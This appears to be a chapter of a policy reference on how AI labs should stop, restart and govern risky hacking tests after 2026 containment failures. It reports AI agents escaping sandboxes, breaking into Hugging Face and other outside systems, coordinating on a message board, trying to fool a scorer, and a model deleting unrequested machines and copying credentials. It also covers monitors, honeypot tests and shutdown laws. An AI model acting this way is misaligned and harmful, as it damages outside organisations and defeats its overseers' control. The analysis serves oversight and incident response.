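The remaining-risk field would have been hard to fill in honestly. A reasonable entry would have been that agents might find another flaw in the package service and use it to reach the internet, with no monitor reading their reasoning. A manager might still have signed the record, but only by explicitly accepting that risk.

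### Searching before signing

On July 6, nobody at OpenAI had put these facts together. If the leaders of the response had filled in the form from what they knew, the known-failures field might have contained only the July 5 compromise, and every control in the next field would have addressed it. That record would have looked more reassuring than the one above because every failure it listed would have had a repair.

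Whoever completes the form therefore has to record not only the results of their search but also which records they searched, which teams they asked and what period they covered. For the July restart, an obvious step was to ask the teams training related models whether they had seen anything similar. Another was to look up earlier alerts involving the package service, which would have revealed the message board if the June 27 responders had recorded what they found.

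Records of network activity would have added more. OpenAI's later timeline shows that an agent first wrote a stray file to the package service on April 20. By June 4 agents were using the service to reach a public site that relays web requests, and by June 17 they were exchanging messages on a second copy of it. The table omits these events because OpenAI does not say that anyone had noticed them by then, but a search before the restart might have found them.

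Asking staff is not enough, because some failures have not been discovered yet. On June 18 an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal and opened some private files. Australian authorities said the files did not include individuals' personal data. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered the incident only on August 11, during a review of its models' activity. Even a thorough survey of OpenAI's employees on July 6 would therefore have missed it.

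A lab can look for such failures by reading a random sample of transcripts. If one transcript in 100 mentions a message board, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one mention. If only one in 10,000 does, the chance is about 3%, so the lab also needs software that searches the whole collection. If the record has only "none known", the approver should ask whether anyone looked, because that wording, unlike "none found in 300 transcripts", doesn't show how thorough the search was.

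## Who can start, stop and restart a test

A warning protects outsiders only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and that person then acts.

### From the alert to the person who can act

Stopping a run in response to a sign of trouble usually takes five steps. Someone has to notice the sign, recognise what it means and report it. A person with authority then has to decide to stop the run, and the stop has to work. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

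A lab can shorten the chain by letting the person who recognises the problem stop the run, so nobody has to pass the warning on. A rule that makes stopping the default also removes the need for a separate decision. The three remaining steps all succeed 73% of the time.

OpenAI's process failed at a different step in each of three cases. The leaders of the July response did not learn what one team had seen in May. On June 27, the on-call staff wrongly let the test continue, and on September 20, the automatic stop did not work.

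Another reason to let junior staff stop a run is that alerts can come on weekends, when senior managers are hardest to reach but the agents keep working. Four important OpenAI alerts, on June 27, July 5, July 19 and September 20, all fell on a weekend.

Responders need software for stopping tests as well as the authority to stop them. In August OpenAI was still developing software that would let responders find and halt tests across the company by workload type, agent type or task. Without it, a responder who decides to stop "all ExploitGym runs" has to find them first.

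### Stopping low, restarting high

A lab should let any one of several people stop a test, but require more than one to agree before it restarts. The person watching a run has the most current information and the least time to decide, and if they stop a harmless run, the lab loses some results and can start again. Restarting is rarely urgent, the evidence is spread across several teams, and much of the harm from a mistaken restart falls on people outside the lab.

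Suppose five people see a genuine warning and each has a 30% chance of acting on it. The chance that someone stops the run is 83% if any of them can stop it, but 30% if only one has the authority. Restarts, by contrast, are safer when more than one person must agree. If any of five managers can approve a restart, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe one, the chance that at least one would approve it is 41%. If two managers must both agree, it is 1%.

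These figures assume that people judge independently, but two managers who read the same summary do not. The second approver should look at some of the transcripts and alerts directly.

Giving many people the power to stop tests also produces false stops. If each of 20 people has a 2% chance of wrongly stopping a sound run, about a third of sound runs will be stopped. A lab can tolerate that when a run takes an afternoon, but not when it takes a week. Reviewing each stop quickly is a better remedy than taking the power away.

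A junior engineer may have the formal authority to end a senior researcher's experiment and still hesitate to use it. A default rule helps because the engineer can follow a procedure without having to challenge anyone's judgement.

Requiring senior approval for restarts has a weakness, because executives are further from the evidence and under more pressure to meet the release date. A senior approver would not have helped on July 7 if they knew only what the leaders of the response knew, so the go/no-go record has to include a search for earlier failures. Executives who must approve every small restart will also stop reading the requests.

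OpenAI lets users of its long-horizon model decide whether a paused session continues, IT Brief New Zealand reports. That is reasonable for an interrupted coding job, because the user knows best what the model was supposed to do, but not for a hacking test.

The following division of authority is this reference's own proposal. It uses the graded rule and severity levels set out earlier.

| Decision | Who should hold it | Main danger | Protection |
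|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one run | The monitor, or anyone watching | False stops | Review within a day |
| Stop every test in an environment | The on-call responder | Large losses from one person's mistake | A second responder reviews the halt after it takes effect |
| Halt a model family | The on-call responder for the first day, then a senior safety or security manager | Nobody has a full list of the copies | An up-to-date register of where each model runs |
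| Restart one run | A reviewer outside the team running the test | Reviewers approve out of habit | Someone checks a sample of approvals |
| Restart after a wider halt | A senior manager outside the research team and a second approver, both signing the record | Pressure to release; incomplete information | Written dissent; at levels 4 and 5, an outside reviewer |

The responder's power to halt a whole model family expires after a day because a halt like this can cost millions of dollars. By then a senior manager should be available, even on a holiday weekend.

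### OpenAI's rules since August

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan. In addition to the severity-based triggers described earlier, the procedure covers warnings from both employees and automated monitors, so it should apply to cases like the one in May. It will specify which teams must join a response, because an agent that gets around a boundary may concern security, safety and training staff at once.

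The procedure will also define who decides whether to pause or end the activity, isolate systems, impose containment measures, notify affected organisations or approve restoration. In its August post, OpenAI also promises clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it. OpenAI has not published who holds any of these powers, so outsiders can't tell whether restarting requires more authority than stopping. It could publish job titles without exposing any individual.

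The more specific rule is that staff should pause an activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. It applies to the most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, which page staff at any hour. Those staff may also end the experiment immediately. The run on June 27 continued because staff saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would need a reason to let it continue.

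How much the rule achieves depends on how OpenAI applies three parts of it:

- **Severity.** The clock starts only for the most severe alerts. OpenAI's monitoring rated some of the later DNS escapes as less serious than the company expected, and an underrated alert may never page anyone.
- **False positives.** OpenAI has not published a definition. The June 27 responders could have called the scanning alert false on the grounds that hacking tests produce scanning, or true because the scanning was real and had left its intended limits. An alert should count as false only if the event did not happen or the test plan explicitly allowed it.
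- **Source.** OpenAI describes the rule as part of its monitoring of models' reasoning, but the June 27 alert came from a network security tool. The planned triggers will include security signals, and the same deadline should apply to them.

The rule also leaves some discretion, since "expected to pause" is weaker than "must pause", and the September 20 run continued well past the 30 minutes.

### What the safety committees approve

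OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, oversees the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It assesses what new models can do and whether their safeguards are adequate, and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. Above the group, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board independently oversees the company's practices.

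As OpenAI describes them, neither role includes approving individual tests. OpenAI's account of July 5 to 7 mentions neither body. The board committee appears later, overseeing the review of the incident that OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21. Both bodies also examined the plan for preventing a repeat, through what OpenAI calls its established governance processes.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out its rules for managing severe risks. The 2025 version made a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving training and deployment decisions, but a hacking test is neither training nor deployment. Anthropic now also publishes periodic Risk Reports, which can examine how it tests models but do not authorise a particular run. In its August account of restarting its cyber tests, Anthropic lists the new controls but does not say who approved the restart.

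A board committee could usefully receive a list of all serious containment failures, restarts and waivers. If OpenAI's committee had received such a list in early July, it could have asked why a compromised service was back in use two days later. A committee that reviews only release decisions would have had no occasion to ask, because OpenAI never planned to release IM1. Sending every test to a board would be a mistake, because directors meet too rarely and know too little about a particular sandbox, and the volume of requests would turn approval into a formality.

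### When an outside firm hosts the test

Responsibility is harder to assign when one organisation supplies the model and another runs the test. In the Irregular case, Anthropic and its contractor misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither checked properly.

Anthropic admits that its programme for monitoring agents had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its August rules assign most of the work to the host, the organisation that runs the test environment.

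| Duty | Under Anthropic's August rules | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Verify isolation | The host checks the configuration before every evaluation | Whether Anthropic sees the result |
| Allow internet access | The host and Anthropic assess together whether they can detect and halt a run that leaves its scope | Who decides if they disagree |
| Watch the run | The host monitors reasoning, actions and network activity | Whether Anthropic watches the same run |
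| Stop the run | The host's monitor ends it and alerts a person | Who may restart it |
| Inform victims | Not covered | Who tells them, and how soon |

The lab and the host should each monitor the test and be able to stop it without the other's permission. Hosts usually reach a model through the lab's connection, so the lab can cut off the model even if it has no access to the sandbox. The lab can often also read what the model writes, while the host has a better view of the network. Before the lab enables the model, the host could send it the results of the isolation check so that the lab can verify them.

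Organisations were also slow to inform each other during the incidents of July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute stopped its runs on July 28 but, according to OpenAI, did not tell the company until August 3. Irregular told OpenAI about the fault in its test environment on July 29, two days after Anthropic had notified Irregular.

Working out what 122 runs had done may reasonably have taken six days, but that was a long time for OpenAI to keep supplying the same model to other testers without knowing. A host could send a two-line warning on the first day and the details later.

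A host that works for several labs may be the only organisation able to see that their failures are connected. Irregular knew that models from more than one company had reached the internet from the same environment. Contracts should allow a host to warn every lab whose models use an affected environment, even if the host must withhold the name of the lab whose model revealed the problem.

OpenAI promised on August 4 to review its approach to outside testing, including scope, internet access, monitoring, stop conditions and how partners report incidents. Irregular is writing a paper on containment practices, and OpenAI plans to contribute to it.

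### Telling the victims

By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, The Straits Times reports. The number comes from a broad review of its models' activity since the Hugging Face intrusion. "Unauthorised activity" can cover anything from a misused account to a compromised server, so the number does not mean that agents broke into more than 100 companies. OpenAI has not published a breakdown.

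It can be hard to decide whom to tell. On July 9, two days before they reached Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI's agents took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. The customer needed to know because the application was its own, and Modal because it could check whether the agents had affected anyone else. Agents also used login details that people at other organisations had accidentally left in public. Those people needed a warning even if the agents had done no damage, because anyone could have found the same details.

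The lab or host that discovers an incident should tell the victims, unless the lab and host have agreed otherwise in advance. Anthropic itself contacted the organisations affected by its first three incidents. OpenAI reports that the parties affected in the Irregular case involving its own model were notified, but doesn't say by whom. Requiring both the lab and the host to notify victims may lead to duplicate messages, but if each assumes the other will do it, the victims may not be told at all.

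Speed matters more than completeness in the first message to a victim. The victim can replace stolen credentials and save its logs before anyone knows why an agent attacked, so the message needs only the time of the activity, the systems and accounts involved, and a person to contact. An explanation of the model's behaviour can follow weeks later.

Victims may want more than information. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, met OpenAI's executives and asked for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences. He also asked OpenAI to release details of the attack so that others could study it. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 met much of that second request. The request for computing resources raises the question of compensation, which a lab would do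 better to settle before a test than to negotiate with a victim afterwards.

### Outside reviewers

Labs have given outside reviewers more access in 2026, though the terms vary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. METR and Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises for the August inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said in August that it planned to work with METR on an independent review of its own incidents.

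A third arrangement gave outside researchers deeper access to a company's systems. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each placed one researcher at OpenAI to examine how it monitored its models, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the premises. The researchers found weaknesses in the monitoring system but had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published their summary on October 22.

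The public learned much less from this pilot than from the August inquiry. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the reviewers agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI remove sensitive information. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, unlike in some earlier reviews. In the August inquiry, METR could tell readers that no unmarked removal had affected its conclusions.

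Some secrecy is justified, because a public description of how to avoid a monitor would help the next agent avoid it. Labs also fear that reviewers will take proprietary information to competitors. But neither reason requires a lab to control whether reviewers can disclose that material was removed. A reviewer could publish the number of removals and whether any changed the conclusions, without revealing what was removed.

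In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators access similar to employees', according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. The pilot had ended by then, so it does not show whether OpenAI is keeping the promise. The agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November are better evidence of that.

All the reviews described here examined models, systems or events, but none of the published terms let reviewers stop a test or prevent a restart. A lab might reasonably resist giving a reviewer that power, since the reviewer could block research without losing anything itself. A weaker right would still help. After a serious failure, the lab could show an outside reviewer the go/no-go record and the evidence behind it before restarting. If the lab went ahead over the reviewer's objection, the reviewer could say publicly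 that it had objected.

An outside review can be short. The August inquiry took only six days on site, and an outside review after the July 5 compromise might have delayed the restart by a week or two.

### What existing laws require before release

Laws on advanced AI mostly deal with published safety policies, released models and serious harm. Some of their reporting duties can apply to a test, but none of the laws discussed here requires a lab to seek permission before running one.

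The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Companies can voluntarily sign an accompanying code of practice to help show that they comply. The code, however, covers serious incidents over a model's whole life and gives companies five days to make an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. An internal model such as IM1 is a difficult case because the Act defines a provider's duties in terms of models that reach the market.

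California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to a developer once it starts training a sufficiently large model, so it can cover tests before release. But most of the incidents it covers must involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it.

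That exclusion probably would not cover ExploitGym, which measures hacking skill and is not designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's July agents got past network controls and tried to fool a scorer. A company could argue either way about whether that amounts to deceiving OpenAI and whether it is connected to catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

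New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses an approach similar to California's but gives developers 72 hours to report.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Under the code, 5 days for such a breach and 2 to 15 days for other incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
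| California's SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophe linked to a model, or dangerous deception of its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | The state |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | A "covered incident" outside structured testing | 15 days | The Secretary of Homeland Security |

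These reports go to governments, so they do not replace notifying victims. Ordinary data-breach laws generally require the company that held the data to tell the people affected. That company may need the lab's records to find out what an agent took.

Hacking laws may not cover containment failures. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow News (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*) that the offence depends on knowingly hacking a website, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. If liability depends on intent, a lab's defence should weaken each time it restarts a test after a known failure, because it can no longer claim to be surprised. No court ruling on the 2026 incidents has settled this question.

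### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its intrusion. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop or shut down their models and to report covered incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order.

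A covered incident could be conduct that the developer did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It could also be concealment from a monitor, interference with a shutdown instruction, or a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal its developer did not intend. The July intrusion would arguably have qualified as a loss-of-control scenario, except that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

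Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes this exclusion. It also notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while the July breach, the best-known containment failure, involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not have applied to that breach, even though it was introduced afterward.

A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents inside another company's servers have left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a lab could reply that the test was still running. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting from reporting only conduct that stays within the limits of the test. Labs could then keep provoking bad behaviour in a sandbox without filing a report each time, but would have to report once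 an agent reached an outsider.

The exclusion was probably not a response to OpenAI's case. The bill's text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI explained it. The date also weakens the concern, cited in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute makes a stronger objection in the same article. He doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion, and he warns that companies may treat a legal minimum as sufficient. He is right about speed in a case like July's. Agents went from reading their first Hugging Face data to running code on its servers in about half a day, so an official in Washington who had to consult two other agencies first would have been too late. The duty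 to maintain a working shutdown is more useful, provided it covers models under test.

An order to stop could also be easier to obtain than permission to restart. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill includes no other procedure for lifting an emergency order and does not specify what evidence would justify lifting one.

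### Congress and the inquiries

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. House Democrats have since elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. He wants Congress to pass the bill before the new session begins in January, and he is also drafting a broader bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, could also change which rules apply. The original version would bar states from imposing new obligations on incident reporting and outside audits, which could limit their ability to close the gaps in their own laws. According to a summary that one of its sponsors released on November 19, a revised version would keep state laws that protect people more, but the revised text had not appeared by November 26.

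Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A power to block releases would come too late to prevent harm from a test. The duty of care might cover tests if it protected outsiders during development. In September, the Senate blocked an attempt by John Kennedy, a Republican, to pass a separate shutdown bill without a full debate (*US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

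For now, federal policy relies on AI companies themselves. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

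Investigators may obtain information that the companies have not volunteered. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming committee chairs have promised oversight of AI companies, although some are lobbying against a single AI panel that would take work from their own committees. Investigators with subpoena powers could ask OpenAI who approved the July 7 restart, what that person had read, and whether anyone objected.

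## Release decisions when a test has to wait

A lab that halts a hacking test after a containment failure may still plan to release the model, even though it doesn't know how dangerous the model is. The lab can delay the release until it can run the test safely, or release the model to a small group. It can also assume that the model has the dangerous capability and apply the safeguards this would require. OpenAI has done all three since mid-2025, sometimes with the same model.

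### Delaying or limiting a release

OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). A delay helps only if the lab uses the time to make the test safe, for example by repairing its sandbox. Otherwise, it will face the same choice again.

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to trusted partners, at the US government's request. It kept testing the model during the 13 days before the general release. OpenAI argued that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and people who defend computer systems.

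A small release reduces the number of people who could misuse a model, and the lab can watch each of them more closely. It gives less protection against a model that strays from its task, because even one user's long-running agent could cause harm. But it can reveal behaviour that tests missed, as limited internal use of OpenAI's long-horizon model did.

### Assuming that a model is dangerous

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can do either of the following:

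- Without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them.
- Plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI normally uses tests to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. With a precautionary rating, it applies the safeguards for a level because it can't rule out that the model has reached that level. The test can then wait, since its result would not change those safeguards.

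In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and use other tools, as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI had already said in late 2025 that it was planning as though each new model could be High in cybersecurity, to prepare safeguards before the test results came in.

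The biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models, are an example of a precautionary rating based on mixed evidence. OpenAI ran four tests of whether the models could help a novice with laboratory work. The models scored above OpenAI's warning level on three, but two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI rated the models High as a precaution and noted that studies of people working in real laboratories might eventually change that conclusion.

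Precautionary ratings are less useful at the top of the scale. A lab that is unsure whether a model is High can apply the High safeguards and lose some convenience if the model turns out not to need them. But Critical has no upper limit, so a lab that assumes a model is Critical still doesn't know how far beyond the threshold it might be, or whether safeguards built for the first Critical model are strong enough.

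### Astra's rating and release

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

In response to the rating, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments inside the company, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored all the model's work as an agent. It paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements and said it would recommend security controls to outside testers. This sequence was better than the one in July, when OpenAI restarted its hacking tests before it had comparable controls.

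OpenAI then tested Astra further instead of relying on the assumption. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. While working on these, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led exercises, it also built working attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system.

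On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first model it had given that rating. The precautionary rating had therefore covered the 25 days before that conclusion. A lab that has to postpone a test could likewise assume the model has the capability, tighten containment and then test for it.

OpenAI released Astra in September but at first limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers doing advanced cybersecurity work. It planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky, and added a monitor that could stop unauthorised actions.

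### What a precautionary rating leaves out

A precautionary rating replaces a measurement of capability, but it gives a lab no information about the model's propensity to misbehave. Two models rated Critical may differ greatly in how often they leave their assigned task. A lab can still plan for bad behaviour; for example, OpenAI's safeguards for Astra cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by people. But the lab must run separate tests to find out how often such safeguards will be needed.

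Some of these tests can run in simulation while the full hacking test waits. After the July intrusion, OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a "honeypot" test, in which a model can attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of tests. Astra never attempted one and still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

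This is encouraging, but OpenAI did not say in its September post how many tests it ran. If it ran 100, Astra's true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, or about 300 attempts in 10,000 runs of the same kind. A model may also behave well in one simulated situation and badly in another, or recognise that it is being tested.

OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that they could stop long-running tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's API stops when an action is flagged.

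These drawbacks are easier to justify once tests have shown that a model is dangerous. When the rating is only a precaution, users may lose useful functions because of safeguards against an ability the model doesn't have.

Assuming that a model has a capability also doesn't help a lab design its safeguards. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so the company designed its safeguards to make large-scale malicious use harder while leaving everyday security work possible. If it had only assumed the model was High, it would have had to guess which uses to restrict.

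A lab can still test whether its safeguards block the requests they should. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But an attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses separate filters and looks for suspicious patterns across conversations.

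### Which tests supported the release of GPT-5.6 Sol?

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, two days after it restarted its hacking tests and while ExploitGym runs that included Sol were under way. Despite the timing, the system card it published that day suggests that OpenAI did not need the results of those runs to decide whether to release the model.

| Test | Role in the release assessment | Sol's result |
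|---|---|---|
| 63 challenges from hacking competitions | Testing for High | 96.7% |
| CVE-Bench: 34 tasks on real flaws in web applications | Testing for High | Slightly better than earlier models |
| VulnLMP: long searches for new flaws in widely used software | Testing for Critical | Credible flaws, but no complete attack |
| ExploitGym | Information only | Better than earlier models |
| FrontierCyber, run by Irregular | Outside evidence | Solved 19 of 197 challenges |
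| Simulated company network, run by the UK AI Security Institute | Outside evidence | Completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts |

VulnLMP is the only cybersecurity test in the card that OpenAI assigns to the Critical threshold. Sol worked on it for days at a time and found serious flaws, but never turned one into a complete working attack. OpenAI took this as evidence that Sol was High but not Critical. It had already rated Sol below Critical in the June 26 preview, before the July tests began.

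The ExploitGym scores in the card also seem to come from different runs than the ones in July. For the card's scores, OpenAI used 869 tasks, limited attempts to two or six hours, and had a second AI system check that the model had exploited the assigned flaw. In July it used 898 tasks and let many agents run for days, and METR understood that those runs did not include the check. OpenAI had also published ExploitGym results for Sol with the June preview.

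Therefore, OpenAI could probably have postponed the July runs without weakening its published case for Sol's rating. Those runs might have shown what the model could do with much more time, which would matter if someone stole it. But the evidence does not support the claim that OpenAI needed the July 7 restart for the July 9 release, or that it released Sol without testing its hacking ability.

Sol's behaviour was the weaker part of the case for release. OpenAI simulated how Sol would act in its employees' coding work and found that seriously unwanted actions, though still rare, were more common than with GPT-5.5. During internal use, Sol deleted three virtual machines that its user had not named and, in another case, copied login credentials between machines without permission. OpenAI disclosed this and advised users to supervise the model on long coding tasks.

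By July 9 OpenAI also knew that agents in an ExploitGym run had taken administrator control of its package service. It has not said whether Sol took part. The card opens with the six findings OpenAI considers most important, and the compromise is not among them. OpenAI should have found out whether Sol was involved as part of its release decision, because the card already described a model that sometimes exceeded its instructions.

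### Containment failures as release evidence

A containment failure can change a lab's estimate of both what a model can do and what it tends to do. OpenAI's technical report describes the July intrusion as a successful attack on "hardened production environments", which is close to the second definition of Critical. Yet OpenAI called Astra the first model at that level, so it did not give a Critical rating to IM1, the model behind most of the attack.

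The intrusion is weaker evidence about Sol's capability. Nearly all the agents in the attack ran on IM1, and they shared their discoveries. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server by reproducing a method another agent had found, but the server blocked its attempts to go further. This shows what Sol could do as part of a group, but not that it could have planned and carried out the attack alone.

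The intrusion is stronger evidence about Sol's propensity because Sol agents acted against real outsiders. A lab cannot be sure from simulations, such as Anthropic's recreations of its own incidents, how a model would behave if the consequences were real.

However, the models in these incidents ran without their release safeguards. Before using a failure to judge a product, a lab should replay the recorded actions through the safeguards that customers would have. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of its main incidents, and that the safeguards for Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. OpenAI believes that its production safeguards would have prevented the July intrusion. When it released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Luna in August, it kept the High rating and safeguards from July.

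The companies' after-the-fact tests are a reasonable argument for keeping a product available, but they don't show that the safeguards would stop a different kind of misconduct.

Anthropic argues that the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack. This is probably true of publishing malicious software. The argument is less reassuring about the underlying tendency to do harm to finish a task, because OpenAI's examples of Sol deleting machines and moving credentials came from ordinary work, not a hacking test.

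### New tests from old failures

Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not warn it of misalignment as severe as its incidents revealed, though it had seen milder signs. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 justified taking part in price-fixing, which it had earlier called unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to a computer to search for users' credentials. Anthropic had described aspects of this behaviour in its system cards but had not expected anything as serious as an attack on a real company.

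Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had mixed signs of being real and simulated and could not be solved within the permitted limits. It has now added a test of this kind to its pre-release checks, along with others aimed at the behaviour in the incidents.

These tests should make a repeat less likely, but Anthropic acknowledges that other gaps probably remain. Developers may also train models to pass the new tests without changing how the models behave elsewhere. A lab should therefore keep some versions of each scenario out of training and vary details such as the type of task and the reason it cannot be completed.

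The lab also has to decide in advance what result would stop a release. Anthropic's newer models did better than Mythos 5 in its simulated hacking exercise but still took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs. Anthropic calls that rate concerning but says uncertainty about the setup makes it hard to know how concerning. Without a preset limit, a lab can easily treat any improvement on the previous model as good enough.

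### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called the previous version of Astra its most aligned model and specifically praised its tendency to stay within scope. Good results for one version are therefore not enough to clear the next, even when their names are nearly the same.

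The decision also shows why a lab can't rely on capability ratings alone. OpenAI had already released Astra with safeguards for a Critical model. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, which a precautionary capability rating would not have revealed.

Cancelling a public release doesn't protect outsiders if employees keep using the model or the lab keeps testing it, as the damage done by IM1 shows.
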